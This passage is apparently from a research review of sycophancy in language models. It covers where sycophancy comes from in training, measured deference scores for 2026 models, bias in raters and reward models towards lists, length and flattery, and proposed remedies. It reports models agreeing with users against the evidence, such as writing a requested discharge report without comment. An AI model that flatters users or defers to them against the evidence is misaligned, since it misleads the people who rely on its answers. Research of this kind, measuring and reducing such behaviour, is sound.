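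This doesn't contradict the mathematics, which describes when tuning increases sycophancy, not where sycophancy begins. It does count against the idea that preference tuning is the main cause, at least in these models. They are all small, with at most eight billion parameters, and Olmo 3's preference data came mostly from machines. Larger models wrote many of the demonstrations, and companies had already tuned those models on preferences, so the open models may have inherited human raters' preference for agreement indirectly. Yang and colleagues also compared the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, using an internal pattern in each model that distinguishes sycophantic from independent replies. In all three, the preferred answers were more sycophantic on average, so the data do push towards agreement, though apparently only weakly.

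### How sycophantic current models are

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how far a model's support for a claim moves with the user's apparent belief. For each of 349 claims, they wrote 32 prompts that ranged from sceptical to credulous but gave no new evidence. Two language models then estimated the probability of the claim implied by each prompt and each answer. The score is the slope of the answers' probabilities against the prompts' on a log-odds scale, multiplied by 100. If a user moves from 50% to 90% confidence, a model with a score of 20 moves from 50% to about 61%, and one with a score of 70 moves to 82%.

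Some companies' leading models of August 2026 scored as follows:

| Model | In conversation | When given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when they had a task to complete. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model that would dispute the claim in conversation may write the report without comment. The researchers kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, so ordinary requests such as debate notes do not explain the difference. The rankings held up when they changed the judging models, but the scores moved by several points. A model that held its position against good evidence would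 also do well on this test.

Sycophancy does not seem to be rising across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) queried 102 models from 17 companies and found that all of them gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it. It found no trend over time.

Averages can hide how a model behaves on difficult questions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared questions that a model answered consistently when asked repeatedly with questions on which its answers were almost evenly split. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, the answers shifted about 40 percentage points more on the split questions than on the consistent ones. The factor p × (1 − p) predicts the same pattern for training, although in this study the pressure came from the prompt.

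Information about the user can also make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models' answers with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 points, from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were artificial, so the effect may differ with real users.

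Comparisons between such studies need care. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which measured sycophancy changed substantially depending on whether the user's view was phrased as a question or an assertion. It also notes that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against human perception.

### Do models reason towards a wanted conclusion?

None of these measurements can show that a model engages in motivated reasoning. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, five chatbots praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. The user's preference may have distorted how the models judged the argument, or only what they wrote about it.

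Psychologists study motivated reasoning by giving people evidence that supports or threatens their political views and comparing how they judge it. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four such studies with ten models and did not find the human pattern. The models had no instruction to answer as a particular kind of person (a persona), so they had no obvious side to take.

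A persona can change how well a model reasons. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that a model answering as a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average than the same model answering as an able-bodied person. This drop reflects a stereotype about ability, not motivated reasoning, because a disabled person would gain nothing from a wrong answer.

Researchers have also begun to test political and demographic personas. A convincing result would need to show errors that favour the persona's side. For example, a model playing a shopkeeper who opposes the closure would misread a table of sales figures when the figures support the closure, but read the same numbers correctly when the labels are swapped. Even this might be imitation, because models are trained on many accounts of partisans misjudging evidence, and gpt-oss-120B reproduced the human framing effect far more strongly when the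 prompt named the effect. For now, there is much better evidence that models agree with users than that they reason towards conclusions of their own.

### Length, lists and tone

Raters also reward features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. This differs from the typicality bias described earlier, because a numbered list in bold type isn't necessarily a familiar way to answer the question. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined Chatbot Arena votes and found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. People also tended to prefer bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's judgments usually favored these features more strongly than people's did.

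Longer answers may win because they contain more content, so the researchers also compared versions of the same answer with and without each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 90% of the time, the one with an affirmative tone 89% and the one with a list 76%. A judge that responded only to content would choose each version about 50% of the time.

A small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 comparisons and added roughly 500 in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. The resulting reward model preferred lists 77.5% of the time, up from 51%. Language models tuned on its scores used more lists and bold type, because changing the format of an answer is easier than improving its content.

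In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or fuller of jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and being preferred), while the reward model favoured them (+0.36).

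The training data are probably one reason. When only one of two answers had a list, human raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time, perhaps because careful answers often contain lists. A reward model can learn to treat a list as a sign of quality and reward it even where it adds nothing. The same could happen with jargon, which makes an answer sound expert. Adding training pairs with the exaggerated version marked as worse reduced disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, but most of the disagreement remained.

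### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement is

penalty = log(m₁ / m₀) / β

or zero if that is negative. In the example with a gap of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, and the model that started at 30% stays at 30%. Of all tuned models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this is the closest to what ordinary tuning would have produced, so it should preserve most of the other benefits.

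The method does not remove the sycophancy that a model starts with, which matters if Yang and colleagues are right about where most of it comes from. It also requires a way to recognise false beliefs, because a penalty on all agreement would lower the reward for confirming that 23 is correct. Training may still produce forms of endorsement that the detector misses, such as mentioning only the facts that suit the user. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version on a language model, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

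### Independent raters

Another option is to have people rate replies to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would produce less sycophantic models, because raters who favour their own beliefs would no longer always share the user's. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own prompts, is consistent with this. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, subjects and raters, so comparing them does not test the conjecture.

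Using independent raters would reduce only some of the bias. A rater who wants answers to be kind will also favour answers that agree with strangers. And if nine in ten raters believe that the answer to the birthday puzzle is 183, an independent rater probably believes it too. Developers could test the conjecture cheaply by asking the person who wrote the prompt and several other people what they believe, then showing them all the same pairs of answers.

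Raters' working conditions might also matter, but the earlier idea that strained raters favour soothing answers remains untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who screen harmful content, and that there is less about those who compare chatbots' answers.

### Do non-human raters remove the bias or copy it?

Replacing human raters with models may not remove the preference for agreement, because the models learned from people. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering answer about 50% of the time. Three chatbots acting as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it more often, 75% to 85% of the time. All three date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models that defer less to users may also be better judges.

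The instructions given to a judge can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with criteria that emphasised a value and others with criteria for its opposite. For all 20 values, emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps to 3 points after 1,000.

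The researchers had chosen values that were likely to have this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can reward sycophancy, but not that they usually do. A developer can inspect written criteria, unlike a human rater's motives, and could have deleted the line about corrections before training began.

Using a program to grade answers removes the rater's bias on questions with a known answer, but training on such questions does not necessarily make a model less likely to side with the user on others. Yang and colleagues found that over Olmo 3's final training stage, which used verifiable rewards, the share of opinion questions on which the model took the user's side rose from 82% to 94%. They did not establish why.
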